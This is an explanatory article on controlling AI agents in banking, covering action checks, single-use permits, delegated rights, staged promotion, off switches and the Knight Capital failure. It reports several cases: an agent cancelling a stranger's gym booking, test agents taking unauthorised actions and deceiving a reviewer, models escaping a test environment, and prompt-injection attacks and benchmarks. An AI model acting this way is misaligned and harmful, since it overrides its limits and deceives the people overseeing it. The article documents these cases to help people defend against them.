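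An agent can find such a gap without an attacker's help. According to SC Media's *The API was built for applications*, a man in Melbourne asked his personal AI agent to move him up the waiting list for a popular gym class. The agent discovered that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It cancelled the place of the person ahead of him, which moved him from fourth to third, and it could not undo the cancellation. Brokers have the same weakness if their order limits exist only on the customer's screen, because an agent that sends orders straight to the broker's servers bypasses them.

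### One refund through the check

Suppose the refund agent has the four limits described earlier: €200 per refund, 50 refunds a day, €5,000 a day in total, and payment only to the account the money came from. A customer complains that the bank charged her €85 twice for the same service. The agent reads the records, agrees with her and proposes a refund. The proposal is a form with the action, the amount, the reference of the original charge, the receiving account and the case number. The agent may attach an explanation, but the check does not use it.

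The check first identifies the agent by looking up its token in a register that lists each agent, its purpose, its owner and whether it is still active. If the token has expired or someone has suspended the agent, the check blocks the action.

It then identifies whom the agent is acting for, which here is the refunds desk, working on this customer's case. The desk can refund any retail customer, but the token for this case allows refunds only to her.

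Next it finds the current refund rule and checks the proposal against the bank's own records. It looks up the charge in the ledger instead of trusting the agent's figure, and confirms that the charge was €85, that nobody has refunded it and that the money would return to the same account. It does not reconsider the agent's judgement that the customer deserves a refund.

The rule also depends on the day's totals. The agent has made 41 refunds worth €4,870, so this one would bring it to 42 refunds and €4,955, both within the limits. If she had asked for €140, the total would have been €5,010, and the check would have escalated the case.

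This total can be wrong when several copies of the agent run at once. If two copies each propose an €85 refund at the same moment, both may read a total of €4,870 and pass the check, and the bank pays out €5,040 in the day. The check has to add each refund to the running total before the money leaves, and subtract it if the payment fails. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026) describes a design for agents in financial markets in which software reserves the amount, confirms the hold, authorises the trade a final time and afterwards compares the result with the records, so that the next decision starts from the right figures.

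The check now allows the refund and issues a permit for exactly this proposal. The refund tool accepts the permit once, within a minute. In short:

```
check(p, token):
    agent  = register.find(token)
    rights = agent.rights ∩ desk.rights ∩ case.rights
    rule   = current_rule(p.action)
    charge = ledger.find(p.charge_reference)
    repaid = refunds already made on this charge

    if agent is not active, or p.action not in rights, or no rule:
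        REFUSE
    if repaid + p.amount > charge.amount:
        REFUSE
    if p.account != charge.account or repaid + p.amount > 200:
        ESCALATE

    lock today's totals
    if count + 1 > 50 or value + p.amount > 5000:
        unlock; ESCALATE
    add p to the totals; unlock
    ALLOW, with a permit for exactly p (single use, 60 seconds)

    # every outcome goes into the log
    # if any lookup fails, REFUSE
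```

The log stores the proposal, the agent's identity, the version of the rule, the totals at that moment, the decision and the reason for it. It should include refusals too. If the agent suddenly proposes sending €900 to an unknown account, the refused proposal may be the bank's first sign that somebody has planted an instruction in a letter.

### Whose rights the agent uses

A token proves which credential someone used, but not what the agent is for or who is responsible for it. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) therefore calls for a register that gives each running copy of an agent its own identity, a declared purpose and a named human owner. Without separate identities, a bank cannot tell from the log which of ten copies went wrong.

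An agent often works for one person through another. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes a bank whose agent can read accounts, explain transactions, start transfers and change payees' details. It acts for a customer-service representative, who acts for a customer. The agent should hold only the rights that all the parties and the task have in common:

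R = C ∩ S ∩ T

where C is what the customer has authorised, S what the representative may do and T what the task needs. Suppose the customer, who can normally manage her own account in full, rings to ask about a card payment she does not recognise:

| Action | Customer | Representative | Task | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read her account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read another customer's account | No | Yes | No | No |
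| Send money from her account | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Change a payee's details | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If the agent used the representative's login, text planted in a payment reference might make it open a stranger's account. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few powers tricks a more powerful program into using its powers for them. Tallam applies the same rule when one agent passes part of its job to another. The first agent may hand on some of its rights, but never more than it has.

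The hard part is specifying T, what each task needs. Banks already keep lists of what customers and staff may do, but few will have a list of what every task needs. If the model decides this, planted text can lead it to conclude that explaining a card payment requires a transfer. The representative should choose the type of task from a menu before the agent reads anything from outside, and ordinary software should assign the rights for that task. If the customer then asks for something else, the representative has to open a second task, which takes a few seconds.

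A bank cannot make this calculation for a customer's own agent that logs in with a shared password. On 19 November 2026 Chia Der Jiun, managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, announced work on a "Know Your Agent" protocol. The protocol would let a bank establish an outside agent's identity, authority and mandate before deciding which transactions to accept, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*. Chia advised customers not to give personal agents their login details in the meantime.

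### Three published designs

MAS had already published a design for the check, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), on 3 July 2026. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists the eight companies that wrote it with MAS: Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is a technical specification and does not set out what supervisors expect of banks.

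The other two designs come from researchers. Gong, Samawi and Medda work at University College London, and Krti Tallam at the AI company Kamiwaza.

| | SAFR | Authority–Inference Separation | Five-plane architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Allow, allow and flag, escalate, refuse | Issue a single-use permit or refuse, with a person's approval where the rules require it | Allow, refuse and six others, such as narrowing the agent's rights |
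| When the check runs | Before each action | Before each action, and again as it takes effect | At seven points, from the agent's plan to the final record |
| What exists | A specification, which member firms have applied to their own cases | A working prototype | The program that makes the decisions |
| Tests | Case studies | 48 scripted scenarios | Random chains of delegated rights and a few replayed attacks |

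SAFR mainly adds a standard form for the proposal, called the governance envelope. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the agent records what it intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. The rest resembles the refund check. A register identifies the agent, a rulebook holds the bank's controls, an engine chooses one of the four outcomes, and a tamper-evident log stores the result.

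*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that affect the engine's decision: whether the bank can reverse the action, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is with regulators and how unusual it is. Some controls, such as an exposure limit, give a definite answer, while others, such as a test of whether the evidence supports the action, give only a probability. A bank should be careful with the second kind, particularly if another language model does the scoring, because planted text might deceive that model too. It would be sensible to let such a score change an "allow" to an "escalate", but never the reverse.

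The outcome "allow and flag", which SAFR calls "observe", means that an action is reviewed after it happens, so it suits small refunds far better than payments to strangers.

The white paper acknowledges that because the agent writes the envelope, a sophisticated injection could make the agent describe a false but consistent series of steps. Boksic recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's calls. His employer, Treblle, sells software that keeps such records, but the advice is sound, and it is why the refund check looks up the €85 charge itself.

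Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install SAFR. Developers can build it into the agent, which then produces a record before each action, or the bank can put a gateway in front of its systems to intercept calls from existing agents. The gateway looks safer because it does not depend on the agent's cooperation. Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, OCBC and others have contributed examples from payments, treasury operations, wealth management document review and drafting material for clients. These examples suggest that SAFR fits real work, but published summaries do not report how many faulty actions the checks stopped. MAS plans a sandbox where banks could let agents manage a company's cash under the company's mandate and the bank's controls.

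Gong and colleagues concentrate on the gap between the decision and the payment. In their design an agent never has a standing right to move money, however good its reasoning. It submits a typed proposal, which they call a financial action intent, and a separate program either refuses it or issues a token for that proposal alone. The system that makes the payment checks the token again. In simplified notation, it executes proposal I at time t only if

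Verify(τ) ∧ Bind(τ, h(I)) ∧ t < t_exp ∧ Unused(n)

where τ is the token, h(I) a fingerprint of the proposal, t_exp the expiry time and n a number that the system accepts only once. The first condition means that the token is genuine. The other three are the tests that the payment program applied to the clerk's approval at the payment-exceptions desk, but here they cover payments that no person approves as well. Marking the number as used and accepting the payment have to happen as a single step, or a quick second request could slip in between. Finance chiefs are adopting a similar control, according to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break*, by tying each approval to an exact amount, recipient and account.

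Gong and colleagues also separate the model's explanation from the recorded result of the check. The log stores a code for why the proposal failed, such as a missing approval, and anyone can rerun the decision from the stored inputs and get the same answer. The model's account of its reasoning helps staff diagnose mistakes but does not affect the outcome. The code explains why the bank's software blocked an action, but not why the bank turned down a borrower's loan.

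In Tallam's design, one component, the reasoning plane, makes every decision. Four others enforce those decisions through the company's existing controls on its network, logins, data and the machines its agents run on. The reasoning plane checks the agent's plan, the data it retrieves, its choice of tool, the inputs to that tool, the action as it happens, the result and the record.

Checking each step lets the bank catch actions that are harmless individually but harmful in sequence. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential report and to email people outside the bank, but it should not do both in one session. Once the agent has read the report, the reasoning plane can revoke its permission to send anything outside. The plane can also rewrite a tool's inputs, for instance to replace names with codes, or undo an action that turns out badly.

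In Tallam's banking case, the check sends every transfer to a person, since the bank cannot simply take back a payment it has made. It also blocks an agent from changing a payee's details after reading an account, a sequence that could divert the customer's money. Taken literally, that rule would stop many honest changes, because anyone updating a payee has normally looked at the account first. A bank would probably want to escalate the payee change to a person instead.

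In another of Tallam's cases, an agent needs approval for refunds above a threshold. It could get round the rule by issuing several small credits or granting the customer a free upgrade. Tallam would therefore base the approval requirement on an action's effect, so that any action that gives away value counts, whichever tool the agent uses. For the refund agent, fee waivers and goodwill credits should then count towards the same €5,000.

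Tallam built only the reasoning plane and simulated the agent and the other four planes. Over 5,000 random chains of delegation, the program calculated the common rights correctly every time and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a right that the agent did not hold. Each record in the log contains a fingerprint of the one before, so deleting a record breaks the chain of fingerprints. In a further test, this exposed 88.2% of 2,000 deletions. The rest removed the last record, which no later record refers to. When the program also signed the newest record at regular intervals, it detected all the deletions.

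### Tests against prompt injection

The prototype by Gong and colleagues has the clearest results on attacks. They wrote 48 scenarios, 12 each for treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. Each set of 12 had two valid actions, nine attacks and one service that the bank paid for but never received. They ran every scenario through three systems. The first let the agent act directly. The second checked each proposal in the software that runs the agent, without a token. The third was their full design.

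| Attack | Direct access | Checks beside the agent | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive amount, wrong asset, expired mandate or missing approval | 16 of 16 succeeded | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Out-of-date policy | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Prompt injection | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Recipient or payment route changed after the check | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Second use of one authorisation | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
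| Valid actions accepted | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The zeros are less impressive than they look because the same researchers wrote the attacks, the weaker systems and the defence, and no live model took part. As they point out, a mechanism that nothing can skip will produce exact zeros in a test of this kind. The middle column is more informative because 12 of the 20 attacks that got past the ordinary checks either altered a payment after approval or reused an approval. A bank that checks proposals carefully but does not tie each approval to one specific payment would be open to the same attacks.

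Live models behave less predictably, and the usual place to test them is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. Agents handle email, online banking and travel bookings while reading material that contains planted instructions meant to redirect them. CaMeL, a defence from 2025, works out the steps of a task from the user's request alone. Text that the agent reads later can supply values, such as a date or a sum, but cannot add steps, and software tracks where each value came from and where it may go. Tallam cites a result in which agents completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. In return, the design rules out data theft through planted instructions, rather than only making it less likely.

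That is a loss of about seven tasks in 97. Some of it is probably unavoidable. If a customer asks an agent to pay the attached bill, the account number has to come from the bill, which a fraudster might have sent. A strict defence must either refuse the payment or ask the customer to confirm the number. Newer models would score differently with and without CaMeL, so the seven points are only a rough guide to the loss from such a defence today.

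The most recent figures on current models, from the 2026 contest described earlier, measure the models' own resistance to hijacking. An action check limits what an agent can do after it has been hijacked, but does not improve that resistance. Suppose planted text takes over the refund agent in 2% of attempts, and one in ten of the resulting proposals passes the check. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 200 times would have a 98% chance of at least one success without the check and a 33% chance with it. Because 33% is still high, the bank also needs the daily caps to limit the loss from each success.

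A bank that tests its own check should separately count the attacks the model obeyed, the obeyed attacks that also passed the check, and the honest requests the check blocked. If it published only the number of attacks that passed the check, a strong check could hide a weak model. The weakness would appear as soon as somebody gave that model a new tool with looser rules.

Some tests should have no attacker. SC Media reports that in 122 test runs by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unauthorised actions. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. No real harm followed, but any check that escalates difficult decisions to a person could be misled in the same way, because part of what the reviewer reads may come from the agent.

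### Where the check falls short

A check enforces the bank's rules exactly as written, including any mistakes. If someone types 2,000 instead of 200 as the limit for a single refund, the check will enforce the wrong limit. Requiring two people to sign each rule change helps, but Gong and colleagues observe that signatures show that the right people approved a change but not that they understood it. *Context Is Not Authority* adds a trial period in which a new rule runs in "shadow mode" beside the old one. The software records what the new rule would have decided without acting on it, so staff can look for surprises before they switch it on.

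Outsiders have a harder time spotting a bad rule because they usually cannot see the rules. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that firms publish a statement of what each agent may do and how well they have tested those limits. A customer or trading partner could then read the limits that the check is supposed to enforce.

An action can also satisfy every rule and still be wrong. If the agent misreads the records and tries to refund a correct charge, the refund passes the check because the charge is real, the account matches and the sum is within the limits. Tallam accepts that the architecture stops an agent from exceeding its authority but does not improve its judgement. Some duties also cannot be written as rules that software can apply in advance. Whether an investment suits a client, or whether a series of trades amounts to market abuse, often becomes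 clear only afterwards, and Gong and colleagues leave such questions to separate monitoring.

Their test included one problem of this sort that software can at least track. In four scenarios the bank paid for a service that never arrived. The two simpler systems marked all four cases as complete because the payment had gone through. The full design kept them open, with a deadline for escalation and the name of the person who could write off the money.

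A check also protects only the actions that pass through it. The agent may still have an old login that works directly on the ledger, or a connector that somebody set up for a pilot and forgot. The best protection is for the ledger to accept changes from agents only with a valid permit, and for the agent to hold no other credentials. Auditors can then compare the ledger with the check's log, and any refund that appears only in the ledger must have bypassed the check. Tallam's broader design may give a bank only part of the intended protection, because every agent framework lets a program intervene when the agent calls a tool, but few let it inspect the agent's plan.

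Staff can create a way round the check too. When the check breaks down, it should refuse every action, which will leave angry customers queuing at the refunds desk within an hour. Unless the bank already has a written manual procedure, with its own approvals and records, someone is likely to switch the check off. The people who hold its signing keys or can edit its rules have more power than any agent, so separation of duties has to apply to them as well. Tallam calls the takeover of the deciding program potentially catastrophic. Rerunning old decisions would expose a takeover, but only if the log is intact.

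The delay from the check itself is small. Tallam's program took 5 to 15 microseconds on average to apply a policy of 32 clauses, while an agent typically needs a tenth of a second to several seconds per step. Issuing a short-lived credential adds tens of milliseconds, and searching or classifying records can take longer, which the simulation left out. A few milliseconds rarely matter for a refund. In currency trading, the price may move between the decision and the deal, so the rule has to allow a small tolerance because a permit tied to an exact rate would often fail.

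Escalation causes much longer delays, because each escalated case has to wait for a reviewer, as the recommender's proposals do. Managers will want to shorten that queue, and the quickest way is to loosen the rules. Tallam suggests setting a target range for escalations instead of minimising them, since too few may mean that risky actions are going through without review, and too many will exhaust the reviewers.

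## Changing an agent's role and switching it off

Managers who want fewer escalations can widen an agent's powers one kind of case at a time, as it proves reliable. This is safer than loosening the rules of the check. They then need a way to take those powers back and a way to stop the agent altogether.

### From observer to executor

Suppose staff handle fee refunds and the bank wants the refund agent to take over. It could move the agent through four stages:

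| Stage | What the agent does | What staff do | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Files a decision that nobody uses | Decide every case as before | Observer |
| Full approval | Proposes refunds | Approve or reject each one | Recommender |
| Sampling | Pays small, ordinary refunds; proposes the rest | Approve the rest and check a random sample of the paid ones | Executor with very low limits |
| Limited execution | Pays anything within its full limits | Handle escalated cases and check a smaller sample | Executor |

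During this shadow-mode trial, staff should not see the agent's answer before they decide, or some of them will copy it. A senior colleague then examines every case where the agent and staff disagree, because the staff may have made the mistake. Lloyds employees had sent only 43% of customers' emails to the right team, compared with 93% for the software that now does it (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2025, *Rise of AI managers*), so software that copied those employees perfectly would have been wrong more than half the time.

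An engineering blog post, tianpan.co's *Shadow to Autopilot* (2026), advises measuring the trial by the range of cases it covers rather than in days. A few days may be enough for common requests, while rare types of transaction may take weeks. The refunds desk might see hundreds of doubled fees in a week but only one request from the family of a customer who has died. The post also advises setting the pass marks before the trial starts. Managers who have already paid for an agent will otherwise be tempted to set them just below its score.

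The biggest change comes at the sampling stage, when the agent first gains execution rights. Its initial limits should therefore be far below the final ones, perhaps €20 per refund and 10 refunds a day instead of €200 and 50.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a similar sequence, in which an agent earns each level separately for each skill. A promotion needs evidence and a recorded decision by a person, while a demotion happens automatically when quality falls. This makes sense for banks, because an unnecessary demotion takes up some staff time, while an unjustified promotion can lose the bank money. *Soei*, a proposal for coding agents, also grants levels by type of task.

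Microsoft already uses such a scheme for agents that repair its cloud network. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) lists the measures used to decide whether to promote an agent: how often it fixes the problem, how long it takes, how often it acts wrongly or needlessly, how often the system has to undo its work and how often engineers overrule it. All of these must stay good for a minimum period. The agents now resolve more than 90% of well-understood faults without a person and make unnecessary repairs in under 5% of cases. Malik reports that none of these unnecessary repairs affected customers, but the system can restore a device's saved settings. A bank cannot reverse a payment to a stranger in the same way, so it would need a much lower error rate before promoting an agent that makes payments.

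One of Weber and Taneja's conditions would not suit a bank. They require the share of outputs that people correct to be below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three rounds of testing earlier. An agent that needed no corrections from the start could never meet the second requirement, and the ceiling alone is enough. Weber and Taneja also recognise that a low correction rate may only mean that the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting errors to find out.

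The manager who will get credit for the savings should not be the only person who approves an agent's promotion. Under separation of duties, the manager would request the promotion and someone outside the team, such as a risk officer, would grant it. Afterwards, the manager still has to monitor the agent. In National Mortgage News' *Digital workers are coming*, Chabria, who works with banks on their agents, describes the managers' role as "to very frequently certify that the agent is performing as expected".

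### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the bank wants to show that the refund agent makes fewer than one error in 1,000 cases. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bank can rule out any error rate that would make a clean run very unlikely, say less than 5%. The borderline rate satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

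because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. After n clean cases, the bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below one in 1,000, the bank needs about 3,000 clean cases. At 40 refunds a day that takes 75 working days. Showing fewer than one error in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases, or about three years.

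If the agent makes one error, the bank needs about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000. It cannot leave out the error and keep counting toward 3,000. Even an agent that averages one error per 10,000 cases, ten times better than the target, has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 3,000. An agent that averages exactly one error per 1,000 cases has a 5% chance of making none in 3,000, so if a bank tested 20 such agents, it should expect one to pass.

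The rule assumes that staff notice every error. If reviewers catch only 70% of them, the bank needs about 4,300 clean cases for the same assurance. It also assumes that the cases are independent. When one software fault charges 400 customers twice, their complaints are almost identical, and handling all of them correctly provides little more evidence than handling one.

Rare, costly errors are a more serious problem. Suppose one refund request in 50 asks the bank to pay a different account. If an agent handles 3,000 requests without error, only about 60 of them are of this kind, which is enough to show only that it gets fewer than about 5% of such requests wrong. These are also the requests a thief would send. The bank should count its evidence separately for each kind of case and leave a person in charge of any kind too rare to test. Even a long record without errors is weak evidence that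 the agent can resist prompt injection, because an attacker keeps trying until something works. The bank has to attack its own agent to learn how it responds.

The 3,000 cases are also evidence only about the model that handled them. After an update, the bank can run the saved cases through the new version in an afternoon and compare the results with the known answers. This should expose an obvious decline, but the new model may try to look up a record that the old one never used, and the saved case may not contain it. Developers may also have adjusted the agent's instructions until it passed those cases. The bank therefore needs some new cases, with a person approving them, before it restores the old limits.

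### What sends an agent back

Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors and risk managers, told Daly (2026), for *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, that a company should reassess its controls whenever it updates the model, connects a new tool, changes a prompt or gives the agent a broader mandate. He would match the response to the risk instead of treating every update equally. For the refund agent, the responses might be:

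| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version | Rerun saved cases, then approve every refund until enough fresh cases are clean |
| New tool | Return to the trial stage for any task that can use it |
| Small change to the instructions | Rerun saved cases and lower the limits for a few weeks |
| New kind of request | Trial for that kind only |
| Errors above a set level | Automatic return to recommender |
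| Suspected hijacking | Off switch |

In its June consultation draft, the FSB warned that a version change can make an AI system perform worse, and that returning to the old version can be difficult or impossible. For example, the vendor may have withdrawn the old model. The bank can still reduce the agent's powers while it tests the new version.

Evidence can also stop applying when the agent has not changed. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent that a firm has tested under certain assumptions about how much prices move and how easily it can trade. If a severe market disruption breaks those assumptions, the old tests are still accurate but no longer show that the agent is safe. The firm could then reduce the size of the agent's trades, require approval for each one or let it only recommend. A new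 fee schedule could likewise make the refund agent's old tests stop applying.

Few banks may be able to respond this quickly. Wei You Pan, the MongoDB executive, says in The Business Times that he raised the idea of immediately adjusting an agent's powers with a senior figure at one global bank, who called it a difficult question that needed more analysis.

Automatic demotion needs a threshold high enough that chance alone rarely triggers it. Suppose staff check 1,000 of a busy agent's actions a week and normally find two errors. A threshold of three errors would demote the agent in about a third of normal weeks. A threshold of six would demote it by chance about once in 60 weeks, but would still catch a fivefold rise in the true error rate in the first week 93% of the time. An agent that makes only a few dozen refunds a week would take too long to produce enough data for this method, so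 the bank also has to watch for complaints and for proposals that the action check refuses.

Microsoft's network agents are demoted automatically at two levels. An agent that fails too often at one kind of repair loses some of its freedom for that kind alone. If failures rise overall, the whole system can fall back to giving advice. *Soei* (2026) likewise proposes demoting a coding agent when, for instance, a model upgrade worsens one of the tracked measures, which it detects using both reruns of old cases and evidence from live work.

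To demote an agent, the bank has to change its instructions, replace its login and remove its tools. McKinsey advises giving each agent an identity with only the permissions needed for its version, setting and purpose, according to Infobae's *Los bancos reducen el trabajo manual con agentes de IA* (2026). If the bank applies this strictly, a new version has no permissions until somebody grants them, so nobody has to remember to demote it.

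A bank that demotes an agent can easily miss actions the agent has already queued. In an example from Shajari, a trading agent places an order while its authority has version number 41. The firm then cuts the agent's trading limit because of new evidence, which raises the version number to 42 while the order is still waiting. A program that only checks whether the order has approval would send it. The program that carries out the trade should instead compare the two numbers and reject the order, which then needs fresh authorisation. In tests with a simulated broker, Shajari's software rejected such outdated orders at a gateway in front of the broker, but it would not have stopped an order that had already passed the gateway.

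### Tighter controls at US banks

Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), published on 23 November, reports that several large and mid-sized US banks are restricting the agents they run themselves. They were reacting to an incident in July, when OpenAI models under test escaped a controlled environment and gained access to systems at the AI company Hugging Face and elsewhere. No bank has suffered such an incident so far. Hindustan Times also carried the story, which relies on unnamed banking and industry sources for these measures:

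| Measure | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| Limiting what agents can reach, for example by separating them from critical systems, and improving the detection of harmful activity | Four |
| Reviewing off switches, and studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials | Four |
| Testing, reinforcing or extending existing access controls, some of which keep passwords and activity records away from agents | Three |
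| Narrower credentials, fewer permitted activities and systems, and isolated test environments | Two |
| Bringing agents into the bank's existing system for managing identities and access | Two |
| Limits on how long an agent can keep working | One |
| Limits on how much work an agent can do | One |
| Records of which systems an agent used, what it did and whether a person approved it | One |
| Tests of backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews | One |

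The evidence is strongest for narrower access. Four sources said that banks were reviewing off switches, so it is unclear how many banks have one that works. The evidence on backup processes is weak because it comes from a single source and the story does not name the banks.

The two measures in the second row belong together because disabling an agent's own login will not stop it if it has found a clerk's password in a shared file. The bank would also have to notice unusual activity on the clerk's login, such as opening 300 accounts in a minute, and disable that login too. The off switches under review would also identify any processes the agent had created, because a scheduled job or a second agent could keep running after the original agent has stopped.

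Activity records are useful only if the agent cannot change them. Planted text could cause an agent to delete the evidence, or an agent might remove entries that show its errors while cleaning up after a failed task. The action check and the bank's own systems should therefore write the log, and neither the agent nor the team that runs it should be able to edit the log. Infobae adds that the bank must be able to reconstruct which data the agent used, which policies applied, what it did and who authorised it. Staff also need these records after an emergency stop to identify unfinished tasks.

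### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

An off switch has to work without the model's cooperation. When someone presses it, the action check blocks every request from that agent, the bank cancels the agent's credentials and queued actions, and the software running it shuts down, along with any copies or jobs it started. The employee on duty should be able to use the switch without asking a manager. Turning the agent back on should require the same evidence and signatures as a promotion.

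Stopping an agent suddenly can itself do harm. Suppose a customer wants to pay her mortgage from a different account, and somebody switches the agent off after it cancels the old standing order but before it sets up the new one. The agent has made no mistake, but the customer will miss her next mortgage payment. Similarly, an agent that freezes a card while it checks a suspicious purchase may be switched off before it can unfreeze the card, and a transfer meant to cover a company's wages may arrive after the payroll deadline.

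Banks can reduce these risks when they design the task. If the agent sets up the new standing order before cancelling the old one, an interruption could lead to a duplicate mortgage payment, which is easier to correct than a missed one. If both changes are in the bank's own database, the software can make them as a single transaction, so that both happen or neither does. It cannot do this for a payment that has already gone to another bank. In those cases the software should save the state of the task at each step, as Malik describes for Microsoft's network agents, so that an employee can see what remains to be done.

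How a bank should stop an agent also depends on the reason. If errors are rising slowly or the agent is near its time limit, the bank can give it no new cases and let it finish the current ones under supervision. If someone may have hijacked the agent, letting it finish could complete a fraudulent payment. The bank should then stop it at once, even if that leaves some cases unfinished, and have staff review those cases straight away.

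When a bank switches an agent off, staff have to do its work. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 fraud alerts a day and nine people review them, at three minutes per alert. If staff need 15 minutes per alert without the agent, the work takes 250 hours a day, or 42 people. The bank will not have 33 spare investigators, so it has to decide in advance which alerts come first and whether to hold or release the payments it cannot check. Loan applications can usually wait a day or two, but a payment to a fraudster may become impossible to recover within hours.

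An older system of fixed rules can serve as a backup for fraud checks, even if it raises more false alarms. A second agent running on the same model is a poor backup because it may have the same fault. Staff who have not investigated a case by hand for a year will be slow, so the bank should practise switching the agent off on an ordinary working day. Otherwise managers may hesitate to stop a faulty agent because they do not know whether the bank can cope without it.

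## How separating the roles limits damage, and where it fails

How much a faulty agent costs before someone switches it off depends on three numbers. The worst-case loss is

L = ℓ × d × n

where ℓ is the most one agent can lose in a day, d the number of days until staff find the fault and stop it, and n the number of agents that fail together. The refund agent can pay out €5,000 a day, so if staff find a fault after three days, the bank loses at most €15,000. If the bank runs twenty copies, each with its own €5,000 limit, and one bad model update affects them all, the figure is €300,000.

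The bank therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each agent. Suppose the twenty copies together normally pay out €30,000 a day. Each needs a limit well above its €1,500 average because any one of them may have a busy day, but they will rarely all be busy at once. A shared limit of €40,000 a day would seldom delay legitimate refunds, and it would cut the three-day loss to €120,000. Without the separate limits, one faulty copy could use up the whole €40,000 by mid-morning and leave nothing for the other copies' customers.

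Separating the roles reduces ℓ. Suppose the payment-exceptions desk sends out €200,000 of corrected payments a day in addition to the refunds. A single agent handling both on its own could misdirect up to €615,000 in three days. With separate roles, the executor can send only €5,000 of refunds a day without a person's approval, and a clerk approves the corrected payments before they go out.

If clerks catch 70% of bad proposals, a hijacked recommender could still get €60,000 a day past them, twelve times what the executor can lose. The hijack would probably not last three days, because the clerks would be rejecting most of the recommender's proposals and someone would ask why within hours. Approval therefore shortens d as well as reducing ℓ, provided the clerks can report a run of bad proposals.

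### Harms the formula leaves out

The formula counts only money that leaves the bank, so it gives an observer a worst-case loss of zero, even though an observer can leak data. The bank can do the same multiplication with records instead of euros. An observer that can read 2,000 customers' records a day and leaks them unnoticed for 30 days exposes up to 60,000 customers. A daily limit on records would reduce that number, but it would not prevent leaks of a single record. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, of the consultancy Deloitte, give the example of a customer-service agent that repeats one customer's personal details to another.

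Spending limits also don't prevent unfair refusals. Goss and colleagues describe an agent that is supposed to settle cases quickly and does so by denying too many claims. It would stay well below its spending limit, and managers might even welcome the low spending. Since most refused customers will not complain, the bank has to track the refusal rate and have staff review a sample of refusals.

The cost of legal breaches is even harder to estimate. A loan agent that rejects applicants without a clear reason may violate fair-lending law, even if most of those loans would have gone bad. The cost depends on the regulator, the courts and how many applicants the agent handled, not on the agent's limits.

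### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a fault in ordinary automated software, with no AI, cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. It had a limit that could have prevented the loss, but the limit was not connected to anything. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

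The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It ran on eight servers, which still held an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg when a customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight's technicians installed new code that replaced Power Peg and reused the switch that turned it on. One of them missed the eighth server, and Knight did not require a colleague to check the work. On 1 August the switch started the new code on the seven updated servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it.

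In about 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent a group of them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account mixed trades from several sources. The monitoring screen lagged and did not display the limits. Engineers then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which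 made those servers run Power Peg too and so increased n in the formula while the loss was still growing.

The account in which the position built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had never linked it to the program that sent the orders. Over the 45 minutes the unwanted position grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have taken effect almost immediately. The SEC faulted Knight for having no firm-wide limit that blocked orders automatically and no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. It also found that a simple double-check of the installation, which is maker-checker applied to a software change, could have averted the event.

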